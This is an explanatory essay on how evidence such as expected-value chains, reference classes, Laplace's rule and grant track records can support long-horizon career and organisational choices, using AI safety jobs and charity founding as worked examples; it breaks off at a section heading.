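# How evidence can justify career and organisational choices made for their long-run effects

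## What a long-horizon case claims and which parts can be checked

A long-horizon case is an argument that someone should take a job, found an organisation or go into government because of how that choice will affect the world decades, centuries or even millions of years later. Many such arguments come from longtermism, the view in moral philosophy that improving the very long-run future is one of the main moral tasks of the present. Others come from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Anyone who acts on a long-horizon case will die before most of the results can be observed. Someone who takes a job to lower the risk of human extinction therefore can't learn from results the way a surgeon can, by counting how many patients recover and changing technique.

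Many current cases concern artificial intelligence. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, he said that many of the people with the best records of forecasting AI had put the chance of AI systems automating AI research that year at about 10 percent. Todd argues that if they are right, there is little time left to influence the outcome, and career choice matters more than it used to. He claims only that people can make a good outcome more likely. Nearly every long-horizon case rests on a claim like this, that an action changes the probability of an outcome.

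Some people have already changed jobs with such aims. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, in late 2025 to help design the character of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which builds frontier AI models. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded and run Open Philanthropy, also joined Anthropic. He argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that for many people a job at such a company will be the best way to steer advanced AI in a good direction. Wiblin states in his introduction that Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife co-founded the company and was its president. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, which draws on three surveys of people the organisation regards as experts, takes a more divided view. It says that such a job is the most useful thing some readers could do, but that some of these jobs might be extremely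 harmful. Informed people therefore disagree about whether such a job does good or harm, as well as about how much good it does.

### Four terms

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a grant has a 20 percent chance of saving ten lives and otherwise has no effect, its expected value is two lives saved.

The *counterfactual effect* of a choice is the difference between what happens if someone makes it and what would have happened otherwise. If a vaccination drive reaches 1,000 children, 900 of whom would have had the vaccine from their own doctors, its counterfactual effect is 100 vaccinations. People often get this wrong for careers by dividing what a whole field achieves by the number of people in it. A comment under *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* points out that a field of 500 researchers probably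 has well over half the chance of success that 1,000 would have, so a person who joins late adds less than the average. The employer might also have hired someone nearly as good instead.

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the standard example in *Cluelessness* (2016). Someone who knows that a coin is about to be flipped, and nothing else relevant to how it will land, should have a credence of one half in heads because the two sides are symmetric. Nothing comparable determines how likely someone should think it is that a given job will prevent a disaster.

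*Deep uncertainty* means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the inputs that an expected-value calculation needs. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy for the research institute RAND, lists three such inputs: the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put on the model's key quantities, and the value to put on the different outcomes. RAND's later *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* gives almost the same list. Two friends discussing a job at an AI company can easily disagree about all three: whether faster AI progress leaves society less time to prepare or keeps a careful company in the lead (the model), how likely a catastrophe is (the probabilities), and how much weight people not yet born should get (the values).

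### Why far-future effects might dominate

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the most developed argument that distant effects should drive present choices in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and most of its benefit falls there. By "the far future" they mean everything from about a hundred years on.

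The first premise is about the number of future people. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper gives the simplest estimate, which assumes a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century. That makes 10 million centuries times 10 billion lives times 0.001, or 100 trillion (10^14) expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable figure is far higher, at least 10^24, because even a small credence in space settlement or conscious digital beings raises the average enormously. They also do the calculations with 10^18 and 10^14, so that readers who distrust those scenarios can see the results without them. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk, Part 1* disputes that the stakes are this large.

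The second premise is that people alive now can affect this future in a predictable direction. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of some decisions fade, so that after a century or two nobody could expect one choice to have done more good than another. For other decisions, they point to persistent states, which are conditions of the world that tend to last extremely long once entered. Extinction is the obvious example, since humanity would not evolve again. Rule by an artificial superintelligence, a system far better than humans in virtually every domain, might be another, because such a system could copy itself and would not age. If the world has not yet settled into a good or bad persistent state, and someone can shift the odds between them, the effect of that shift does not fade.

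For asteroids, they take a chance of 1 in 150 million that an object more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in the next hundred years, a 1 percent chance that the impact would kill everyone, and a 5 percent proportional cut in that danger if people saw the object coming. The product is about 1 in 300 billion. Finding nearly all the remaining objects would cost at most $1.2 billion, so on the 10^24 estimate each $100 adds about 300,000 expected lives. Antimalarial bednets, their benchmark for doing good in the near term, save about 0.025 lives per $100. On the 10^14 estimate, however, asteroid detection adds only 0.00003 expected lives per $100, fewer than bednets save. They present asteroid detection as their most scientifically robust case, but astronomers can supply only the first of the three factors, and the 1 percent and 5 percent are assumptions.

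The figures for AI rest on less evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction within the century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. Together these assumptions give a cut in risk of 1 in 100,000, which comes to a trillion lives per $100 on the 10^24 estimate and 100 lives per $100 on the 10^14 estimate. They acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for such estimates. They cite expert opinion on the size of the risk, from a survey of 352 AI researchers with a median answer of 5 percent, but they cite no source for how far money reduces it, and the 1 percent is their own judgement.

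Greaves and MacAskill first scale their argument down from society's spending to an individual's donations. If $1 billion buys a certain cut in risk, $10,000 buys about a hundred-thousandth of it. A small donor's power to do near-term good shrinks by the same factor, so the comparison between the two doesn't change. They then extend the argument from money to labour, using the example of Adam, a graduate who can train as either a development economist or an AI safety researcher. They think that the reasons for funding AI safety over poverty relief also favour training in AI safety for him. The argument extends more directly to organisations, because donors need somewhere to send money and researchers need somewhere to work. Their paper also counts research on which interventions work, and funds that save money for later use, among the ways to help the far future, and both require someone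 to build an institution. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case for longtermism may even be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

Philosophers sympathetic to longtermism have described limits to the case for it. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that the standard case concerns a small set of risks and a small set of choices. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, argues that the class of decisions in which far-future effects outweigh all others may be narrower than many longtermists suppose. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) collects chapters from supporters and critics. Greaves and MacAskill also say that the neglect of these problems is crucial to their argument. In 2021, the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending under $30 million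 a year on it, and every person and dollar added since then lowers what the next one is likely to add.

Greaves and MacAskill's argument gives a reason to care about distant effects, but it leaves open whether a particular job would make those effects better or worse. They say it would be too pessimistic to insist that spending on AI safety is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That is a fair claim about a grant for safety research. It is much less obvious for a salaried role at a company that also builds AI systems, where the same hire may help with both safety and building the systems.

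### Writing the case as a chain

A long-horizon case is easier to examine when its author writes it down as a *chain of claims*, the steps by which the job or organisation would lead to the long-run result. For a safety role at an AI company, the chain has five claims: the person gets the job and stays in it, they do useful work, the company adopts that work, the adoption changes the probability of a catastrophe, and the change lasts.

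A *near link* is a step whose outcome someone can observe within years, and a *far link* is one whose outcome nobody can observe in time to guide the choice.

| Link | Near or far | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the role and stay | Near (months to a few years) | The application itself; hiring and departure rates among similar people |
| Do useful work | Near (one to three years) | The work; the opinion of people who know the field; whether others build on it |
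| Have the company adopt it | Near (a few years) | Company rules before and after; decisions to release or hold back a product; accounts from staff |
| Change the probability of a catastrophe | Far | Causal models, expert judgement, comparison with other technologies |
| Have the change last | Far | Arguments about persistent states; the survival of earlier rules and institutions |

Even the near links are harder to check than they seem, because people have to establish both that an event happened and that it depended on the person. Suppose a company adopts a testing procedure that a new employee proposed. It is easy to confirm that the procedure is in place, but nobody can observe what the company would have done without the employee. It might have adopted the same procedure six months later because a customer or a regulator asked for it. To judge whether the change depended on the employee,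 people have to compare similar teams or companies, or ask those who made the decision.

The far links are much harder to check. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 5 percent, the median in the researcher survey, and a change in company practice lowers it by 1 in 10,000. An observer would need to watch close to 40 million histories with the change and as many without it to detect that difference with ordinary statistical confidence. We have only one history, so data of the usual kind can never confirm the number, and anyone who states it is relying on a model or on someone's judgement. Some models are still better than others. For example, a model based on a failure that engineers have produced in the laboratory and know how to prevent is better than one based only on a story.

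Whether a change lasts depends on decisions that people have not yet made. Lempert and colleagues treat it as a defining feature of the long term that future people will shape it and may undo what their predecessors set up. There is some historical evidence that arrangements can survive. Greaves and MacAskill recount that Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, with a quarter of the money to stay invested for two hundred years. By 1990 the bequests had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million respectively. Such examples could mislead if people remember the funds that survived and forget the rest, but Greaves and MacAskill reply that, as far as they know, there were never large numbers of failed long-lived government funds. Even if they are right, a trust fund's survival is only limited evidence that a safety rule would last inside a company that may change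 its owners, products and policies within a few years.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented to show how such a calculation works. They are not estimates for any real job.

A candidate is considering a safety role at an AI company. The chance that she gets in and stays long enough to matter is 0.5. If she does, the chance that she does useful work and changes company practice with it is 0.1. If practice changes, the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone falls by 1 in 10,000. Multiplying these gives the expected benefit:

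0.5 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million.

Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. If the candidate took her 0.1 from a list of all applicants, including those who never got in, she would be counting the difficulty of getting in twice. The calculation also assumes that nothing later reverses the cut in risk.

Her presence also adds to the risk, because it helps the company move faster, for instance by making its products easier to sell, and faster progress leaves everyone else less time for precautions. Suppose this adds 4 in a million to the risk of catastrophe if she enters. She has a 0.5 chance of entering, so the expected increase is 2 in a million. The net effect is still to reduce the risk by 3 in a million. Among the 8 billion people alive today, that is 24,000 expected lives saved, a very large benefit from one career.

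Now triple the speed-up figure, from 4 in a million to 12, and leave everything else alone.

| Added risk from speed-up, if she enters | Expected cost | Net reduction in risk | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | 2 in a million | 3 in a million | 24,000 saved |
| 10 in a million | 5 in a million | 0 | 0 |
| 12 in a million | 6 in a million | −1 in a million | 8,000 lost |

The same job, done equally well by the same person, now results in an expected loss of 8,000 lives. Whether the job does more good than harm therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured. Measuring it would require knowing how much sooner powerful AI arrives because of one hire, and how much each month of earlier arrival adds to the danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports that there is a good deal of research on when transformative AI will arrive, but apparently much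 less on how the date of arrival affects the risk.

The candidate's decision depends on her chance of changing company practice. At the original speed-up figure, the net effect reaches zero if that chance drops from 0.1 to 0.04, so a careful look at what people in similar roles have achieved could overturn the decision. Her chance of getting the job is the easiest thing in the chain to find out, but it can't change whether the net effect is positive or negative, because it multiplies the benefit and the harm equally. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 would only make the net gain or loss larger. Counting future generations makes it more urgent to get the direction right but doesn't help determine it. With 10^14 future lives in place of the 8 billion, the original case yields an expected gain of 300 million lives, and the version with the tripled speed-up yields an expected loss of 100 million.

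Errors in these rough estimates also multiply. If each of the three factors in the benefit could be three times too high or too low, the benefit could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 90 in a million. The upper limit would be 135, but the chance of entry can't exceed one. The cut of 1 in 10,000 is particularly uncertain. It is ten times the minimum that Greaves and MacAskill expect from $1 billion of spending, which may mean that one company's practices matter a great deal or that the invented figure is too generous.

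Real attempts at this arithmetic show a similar spread. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* introduces the "microdoom", a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. In one of its models, each additional career averts 49 microdooms, compared with 3 for the invented candidate. The post calls its models "extremely naive and simple", assumes a risk from AI above 20 percent, and warns that the result is very sensitive to how many people already work in the field. Both figures come from multiplying assumptions, so the 49 should not be treated as better informed than the 3.

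### Justified choices and lucky ones

Suppose the candidate takes the job, the company changes its practice, and fifty years pass without a catastrophe. Greaves distinguishes two senses in which taking the job could have been the better choice. One act is objectively better than another if its consequences are in fact better. It is subjectively better if its expected value is higher, given the chooser's credences at the time (or, on a variant Greaves mentions, given the probabilities that the chooser's evidence supports). A good or bad outcome therefore doesn't settle whether a choice was justified in the subjective sense.

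Greaves thinks people can know almost nothing about the objective question of which act has better consequences. Helping an old lady across the road delays other travellers by a few seconds, and those delays eventually affect which children the travellers conceive, and so everything those children do. Nobody can therefore be much more than 50 percent confident that helping her had better consequences over all of time than walking on. Helping can still be justified, because there is no reason to expect the hidden effects to favour either option. They cancel out in the expected values, leaving the visible benefit as the difference between the options. Greaves limits this reply to cases where the reasons are balanced in this way. It does not cover choices with substantial but inconclusive reasons on both sides about their long-run effects, which she treats as complex cluelessness.

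The fifty years without a catastrophe are therefore almost no evidence about whether the candidate decided well. With a starting risk of 5 percent, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe was 95 percent without her contribution and 95.01 percent with it. A catastrophe would be equally weak evidence. A critic can fairly judge the evidence she had when she chose, by asking whether she had looked at what similar employees achieved, put a figure on the speed-up, and consulted people who expected that figure to be high. If she never considered the speed-up, her choice was a poor one even if the outcome was good.

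Another mistake is to treat an argument as evidence because nobody has refuted it. *Against longtermism*, a critical essay, opens by quoting an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, which says readers should lean towards strong longtermism "unless and until some objection proves damning". That rule is too permissive for choosing a job. The argument that safety staff make a company's models less dangerous has no known flaw in its logic, but neither does the argument that they make the company more trusted, richer and faster. The two arguments point in opposite directions, so the lack of a refutation cannot favour either. Evidence for a claim is something a person would be more likely to find if the claim were true than if it were false. A coherent story about safety teams changing a company's practice is therefore not evidence that they can, but it would be evidence if a company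 had a record of delaying product releases because its safety team objected.

In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill are more careful. They grant that their probabilities have little objective support, and they note that a set of credences can be unreasonable even if there is no watertight argument against it. A sceptic could consistently hold that only 10^14 future lives are at stake, that the risk from AI is 0.001 percent, and that $1 billion would remove only 0.001 percent of that risk. AI safety spending would then save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets would. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination of credences unreasonable, but they concede that the matter is contentious and that the key quantities need much more research.

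The same test applies to the optimist. A speed-up figure of 4 in a million is internally consistent, and so is one of 12 in a million. A candidate who picks the lower figure because no one has shown it to be wrong has not yet given a reason for taking the job. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* values an early-career researcher at the equivalent of a few million dollars in donations a year. However, it offers the calculation only to show what a certain set of assumptions implies, and recommends that readers put in their own numbers.

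## Choosing a reference class and finding a base rate

The candidate in the invented example had a 0.1 chance of changing her company's practice, and nothing supported that number. She could get a better one by counting how often earlier people in similar jobs managed it. Those people would be her *reference class*, a group of past cases that someone takes as comparable to the one in hand. The share of them who succeeded is the *base rate*. Finding and using one takes five steps:

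1. Name one near link, and say what would count as success and by when.
2. List several reference classes to which the case belongs.
3. Find the rate of success in each, making sure that the count includes the failures.
4. Combine the rates into one estimate or a range.
5. Adjust for whatever makes this case unlike the others in its class.

### Where the method comes from

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls leading a team in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook on decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years, and that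 the present team was slightly below average. Minutes earlier, Fox had made the same optimistic guess as everyone else. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the book.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky later named the two ways of forecasting. A forecaster who takes the *inside view* reasons from the plan and its particular circumstances, while one who takes the *outside view* sets those details aside and looks at what happened in a class of similar cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) trace overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view and argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Kahneman has the forecaster start from the base rate and then adjust it. He admits that the close match between Fox's seven to ten years and the actual eight was a fluke and shouldn't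 count as evidence for the method.

Transport projects supply better evidence, at least of the problem. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20 percent for roads. Rail passenger numbers fell short of forecasts by an average of 51 percent. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argues that if poor data were to blame, the errors would average near zero and shrink over time. He blames optimism, and also deliberate misstatement by promoters competing for funds.

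His remedy, *reference class forecasting*, is to collect comparable finished projects, work out the distribution of their results, and place the new project in that distribution. He calculated from 172 road projects that a planner who adds 15 percent to the budget has an even chance of staying within it, and one who adds 32 percent has an 80 percent chance. The promoters of a second tram line in Edinburgh had budgeted about £320 million, including an allowance for optimism. Reviewers applied the corresponding figures for rail and got £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80 percent chance, without having to predict what would go wrong. Flyvbjerg would let managers make a smaller correction only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their predecessors did. A founder who thinks she is better than most founders could apply the same rule to herself.

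The paper describes the first practical use of the method, so it shows how large the errors were but not how well the corrected budgets turned out. Forecasting tournaments offer some evidence on how well the method works. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the Good Judgment Project, a team that won four years of contests sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The team trained forecasters to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of a question, and to average multiple estimates. However, it also picked talented people, put them in groups and combined their answers with an algorithm, so its victory is weak evidence about the effect of reference classes alone.

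### One person belongs to many classes

Every case belongs to many classes, and the rates in those classes differ. This is the *reference-class problem*, which the logician John Venn discussed in the nineteenth century. For example, 80,000 Hours' *What are your chances of getting elected to Congress, if you try?* (2015) works out the odds of getting into the US Congress from several starting points.

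| Starting point | Estimated odds | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone living in the US | 1 in 600,000 | 535 seats and 320 million people |
| Harvard Law graduate | 1 in 375 | 18 in office out of about 20,000 aged 40 to 75, scaled up for turnover |
| Past or present congressional staffer | 1 in 330 | 102 in office out of about 100,000 aged 40 to 75, scaled up for turnover |
| Staffer who hopes to win a seat | 1 in 40 | The staffer row, and a guess that 1 in 8 staffers hope for this |
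| Harvard Law graduate who would consider running | 1 in 8 to 1 in 12 | The graduate row, and an estimate from contacts at the school that 1 in 30 to 1 in 50 would |

A Harvard Law graduate who works in Congress and wants a seat belongs to all five classes. People in the narrower classes resemble her more, but the evidence for those classes is weaker. For example, if 1 in 4 staffers rather than 1 in 8 hoped to win a seat, the odds for a hopeful staffer would be 1 in 80. The first row also exaggerates the contrast because it counts people in office at one moment, while the other rows count people who ever get in.

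She also can't tell from the odds whether to become a staffer. Staffers may do well because the work gives them experience and contacts, or because the jobs attract people obsessed with politics. 80,000 Hours says it can't separate these two explanations with its data. A base rate is a forecast for people of a certain kind, and the counterfactual effect of joining them is a different quantity that may be much smaller.

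British figures vary just as much. 80,000 Hours' *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?* (2012) puts the chance that a randomly selected Briton is, has been or will be a member of parliament at 1 in 20,000. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reports in *Oxford Union ex-Presidents have 1 in 3 chance of being an MP* that the same organisation traced people who led the university's student union or its debating society between 1974 and 1985. About one in three of those who attempted a parliamentary career won a seat. The count of attempts may leave out former presidents who wanted a seat but gave up early, which would raise the rate.

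Picking a reference class because its members are famous for succeeding can also give a rate that is too high. 80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician* considers Oxford's degree in philosophy, politics and economics, whose graduates made up about 5 percent of members of parliament and 20 to 25 percent of the cabinet and shadow cabinet. It uses a share of about 15 percent, partly because a group that stands out this much will probably do less well in future. It still reports an error of at least a factor of ten in its final figure, which is for influence over public spending rather than the chance of election.

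80,000 Hours compiled all these odds, and it isn't neutral about them. In *US electoral politics*, it tells readers they have a good chance of being better officials than whoever they would replace. But it publishes its assumptions, so a sceptical reader can change the guess about staffers and see how the odds change.

There is no formula for choosing the right reference class. It helps to list the candidate classes before looking up their rates, because otherwise it is tempting to keep the one with the most encouraging rate. Classes defined by something that plausibly affects success are preferable. If two reasonable classes give rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 40, an honest estimate is the range between them.

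### What people mean by "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, thinks people should stop using the term "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) lists what he has heard people use it to describe: using reference classes, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a bias by intuition, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only 20 percent of uses involve a reference class. He worries that the other methods benefit from a good reputation that only reference classes have earned. He doesn't object to the methods themselves, but wants people to name the one they are using.

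One reader replied that distinguishing inside from outside views often improves their predictions, and that people misuse plenty of good concepts. They would keep the term "outside view" and ask speakers what they mean by it. Another reader reserves it for the difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the moderate version sensible but stood by his own. The dispute is mostly about vocabulary. If someone said that on the outside view most new charities fail, both sides would ask which charities they meant, and how many.

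### Founders, and people who leave

The usual measure of success for new companies is survival. Official US statistics have long shown that roughly half of new business establishments are still open after five years. Government statisticians have no stake in the result, but survival is a poor measure of success for a charity, which can stay open without helping anyone as long as donors keep paying.

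Charity Entrepreneurship, now also called Ambitious Impact or AIM, trains founders and helps them start charities. Its 2023 post *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* covers 23 charities launched over four years. It estimates that 40 percent match or beat the most cost-effective charities in their fields, 40 percent are in a steady state, and 20 percent "have already shut down or might in the future". We can't calculate a survival rate from these figures because the last group combines charities that have closed with ones that might close. The organisation made the estimates itself, and the post also invited people to apply to its programme.

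Commenters found the 40 percent success rate hard to believe, and one of them would have expected about 5 percent. Joey Savoie, the co-founder, replied that few charities compete on impact, and that a charity can succeed without reaching the enormous size that investors want from a company. He thought perhaps 1 in 25 of the charities had a significant chance of meeting that stricter standard. So the same organisations could have a success rate of 40 percent or 4 percent, depending on the definition.

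A later figure, from the trustees' report of Charity Entrepreneurship (2025), depends on an outside funder's decisions. Nine of the organisation's charities, almost 20 percent of those launched, had received money from GiveWell, which evaluates charities and mainly funds global health work. The share leaves out good charities in fields that GiveWell doesn't fund, and some of the others were too new to have had much chance of funding. Neither percentage applies to founders in general, because the programme selects 10 to 20 participants from thousands of applications and gives them researched ideas, co-founders and access to seed money. Giving What We Can's *AIM*, a page on a fund that supports these charities, says that to the organisation's knowledge no impact-focused evaluator had directly assessed the programme.

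Figures on how many people leave a cause are harder to find, partly because people who have left tend to stop answering the cause's surveys. The figures also depend on what counts as leaving. According to the dates in its trustees' report, Charity Entrepreneurship had seven senior managers at the start of April 2024, and four of them had left those posts by the end of March 2025. Two of the four had by then joined its board, so at most two had left the cause. Seven people in a year of restructuring can't give a base rate for anyone else, but the example shows why job turnover is a poor measure of lost commitment.

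Even a modest annual rate of leaving adds up over a career. If 10 percent of people left each year (an invented figure), 59 percent would remain after five years and 12 percent after twenty. A constant rate probably overstates the later losses, because the people most likely to leave go first. Still, anyone whose case depends on twenty years of work should allow for the chance that they will leave sooner.

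### Estimating a founder's chance

Suppose a founder wants to start an organisation that advises governments on AI safety. She defines success as getting one government to adopt one of her recommendations within three years. The numbers here are invented. Among policy charities that came from an incubator, 8 of 40 (20 percent) met her definition. Among small think tanks that started without an incubator, 3 of 60 (5 percent) did.

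The simple average is 12.5 percent. Pooling the records gives 11 out of 100, but that weights the classes by how many cases she happened to find rather than by how closely they resemble her. If she thinks the think tanks deserve twice the weight, she gets 10 percent.

She also has three years of guaranteed funding. Suppose that such funding was twice as common among the successful think tanks as among the failures. That doubles the odds for the think-tank class from 1:19 to 2:19, or from 5 percent to 9.5 percent. If every incubated charity had similar funding, their 20 percent already includes its effect and needs no adjustment. Averaging 9.5 and 20 gives about 15 percent. If she had instead doubled the odds on the original average of 5 and 20 percent, she would have got 22 percent, because she would have counted the funding twice for the incubated charities. The claim that funding doubled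 the odds is also weakly supported, because the record includes only three successful think tanks.

### When there are few successes or none

Now suppose the candidate for the safety role finds ten people who held similar jobs, and none of them changed company practice. Ten failures don't show that success is impossible, so zero is a bad estimate. The usual repair is the *rule of succession*, which comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the chance that the next case succeeds is

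(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule follows from treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing any cases. The estimate is the average of these rates, each weighted by how well it predicts the record. With no successes in ten cases, the estimate is 1/12, about 8 percent; with one success, it is 2/12, about 17 percent.

In the invented example, the job did more good than harm if her chance of changing practice was above 4 percent. An estimate of 8 percent favours the job, but the ten cases are weak evidence about whether the true rate is above or below 4 percent.

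| True success rate | Chance of seeing no success in ten cases |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | 82 percent |
| 4 percent | 66 percent |
| 10 percent | 35 percent |
| 20 percent | 11 percent |

Ten failures favour a true success rate of 4 percent over one of 10 percent by less than two to one. She would need roughly a hundred comparable cases to tell those rates apart with ordinary statistical confidence, and that many may not exist.

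Her starting assumption therefore largely determines the result. With no cases at all, Laplace's rule gives a chance of one half, which is far too high for something as hard as changing how a company operates. Suppose she estimates a success rate of 1 in 50 from a broader class, such as specialists who try to change practice in other industries, and gives that estimate as much weight as 50 cases of her own. Adding her ten failures gives 1 success in 60, or 1.7 percent, which is below the break-even point, so the same ten cases are now a reason to turn the job down. She would learn more by improving the broader estimate than by finding an eleventh person.

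### Links without precedent

All of this works for near links because many people have applied for jobs, started charities or run for office, and others could observe the results. Far links mostly lack such a record. For example, nobody has a list of past changes in company practice showing how much each lowered the chance of human extinction. Mellers and colleagues note that some important risks have no reference class, perhaps because the event has never happened, and that people must then state their beliefs directly as probabilities. Flyvbjerg accepts that forecasts from precedent can miss outcomes more extreme than any on record.

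If we apply Laplace's rule to extinction anyway, the result depends heavily on when we start counting. Our species has survived for about 3,000 centuries, which gives a risk of about 1 in 3,000 for the next one. Someone who thinks that nuclear weapons changed the situation could count the eight decades since 1945, which gives a risk of 1 in 10 for the next decade. Over a whole century, the second count gives a risk of just over one half, more than a thousand times the first figure, although both counts rest on the same record of unbroken survival. Anyone alive to examine that record would also find no extinction in it, however high the risk had been. Most of the people now making these choices worry about AI, but neither count includes a case of that technology, and many writers hold that extinction from AI has no usable reference class.

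Past cases can provide a base rate for parts of some far links. The candidate can't find out how often a safety rule lasts a century, but she could find out how often companies in other dangerous industries kept a costly safety rule for ten years after a change of owner. A low rate would be a good reason to doubt that her change would last, but a high rate would not settle whether it would survive the ninety years after that.

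## Reading the track record of people, programmes and funders

A base rate describes a group, so people usually adjust it for one person or organisation by looking at a track record, such as what an employer has produced or what an applicant did with their last grant. A good record can show that people are competent, deliver what they promise and admit failures, but it can't show that their work improved the long-run future.

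Robert Miles makes videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. He received $39,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for projects meant to improve the far future. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the two years after it averaged 107,000. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, rated the grant more successful than expected, but said the deciding factor was probably whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was still uncertain and hard to measure. Miles's record is good evidence that his next video will find an audience, but it is very weak evidence about the risk from AI, and would remain so even if his videos drew many more views.

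It is easier to check whether an organisation admits its failures. 80,000 Hours (2025) spent $4.8 million on paid marketing over two and a half years, then concluded from an internal analysis that the advertisements weren't attracting promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It published that conclusion and cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. High Impact Professionals (HIP), which helps people move into careers it considers high-impact, removed a few career moves from its 2025 figures because they had never happened. Such corrections are a reason to trust an organisation's other numbers somewhat more, but it still chooses which failures to publish. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its review is more positive than it would otherwise be, partly because challenges are harder to write about clearly.

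Track records also tend to look better than they should, for four reasons. They omit people who failed or left. Successes get credit in hindsight that nobody would have given in advance. Several organisations claim credit for the same result. And papers, hires or adopted policies are counted in place of a goal that can't be measured directly.

### Grants with missing results

Sempere reviewed 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, leaving out five more because of possible conflicts of interest. He searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, and mostly worked without consulting anyone else. He did not compare the grantees with applicants the fund had rejected.

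| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, but by his own count 11 of the 23 grants (48 percent) did at least as well as expected. Those 11 grants received about 40 percent of the money, which is closer to the rate he gives.

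The success rate depends more on how the six grants with very little information are counted than on the choice of measure. It is 48 percent if all six failed, 74 percent if all six met expectations, and 65 percent if they are left out. Sempere at first took missing information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found that a few had apparently produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

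Hindsight is also a problem, because Sempere compared results with expectations at least two years later, when he could see the outcomes of many of the projects. It is better to compare results with what the funder wrote at the time. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains the reasoning behind one of the two rounds, so anyone can check whether a later success is the one the fund was hoping for.

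Luck can also produce an impressive record. Suppose 100 funders each make ten grants, and every grant has a 10 percent chance of a major success no matter who makes it. On average, about one funder will have four or more major successes. That funder will look very skilled to anyone who doesn't know about the other 99.

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Sempere tried to do the same for whole organisations. He hoped to see whether he could estimate their impact numerically, as GiveWell does for health charities, but did not get that far. He also reports two significant mistakes and about six minor ones in his review of the grants, which is a lot for such a short list.

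Sempere's main difficulty was that he had to rely on proxies. A British parliamentary group for future generations had recruited 75 parliamentarians and spent only about $40,000 in 2020, but said it had not yet changed any government policy. Sempere still thought it promising because it was building the capacity to do so. For the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, he admitted using its status as a delayed sign of quality. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food after a catastrophe such as nuclear war, had a model giving about 95 percent confidence that extra money for its field would do more good than extra money for AI safety. With Sempere's inputs, the figure fell to about 50 percent. He thought that was still a decent case for the field, but a donor can learn little from it about whether this organisation is any good.

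A commenter under *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* doubts that better data would solve this. They argue that the problems are so complex that even visible progress on a project may be a poor proxy for success. I think this doubt applies less to projects whose next step is well understood, such as building a stockpile, because progress on them is a better sign of success.

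### Career advice and shared credit

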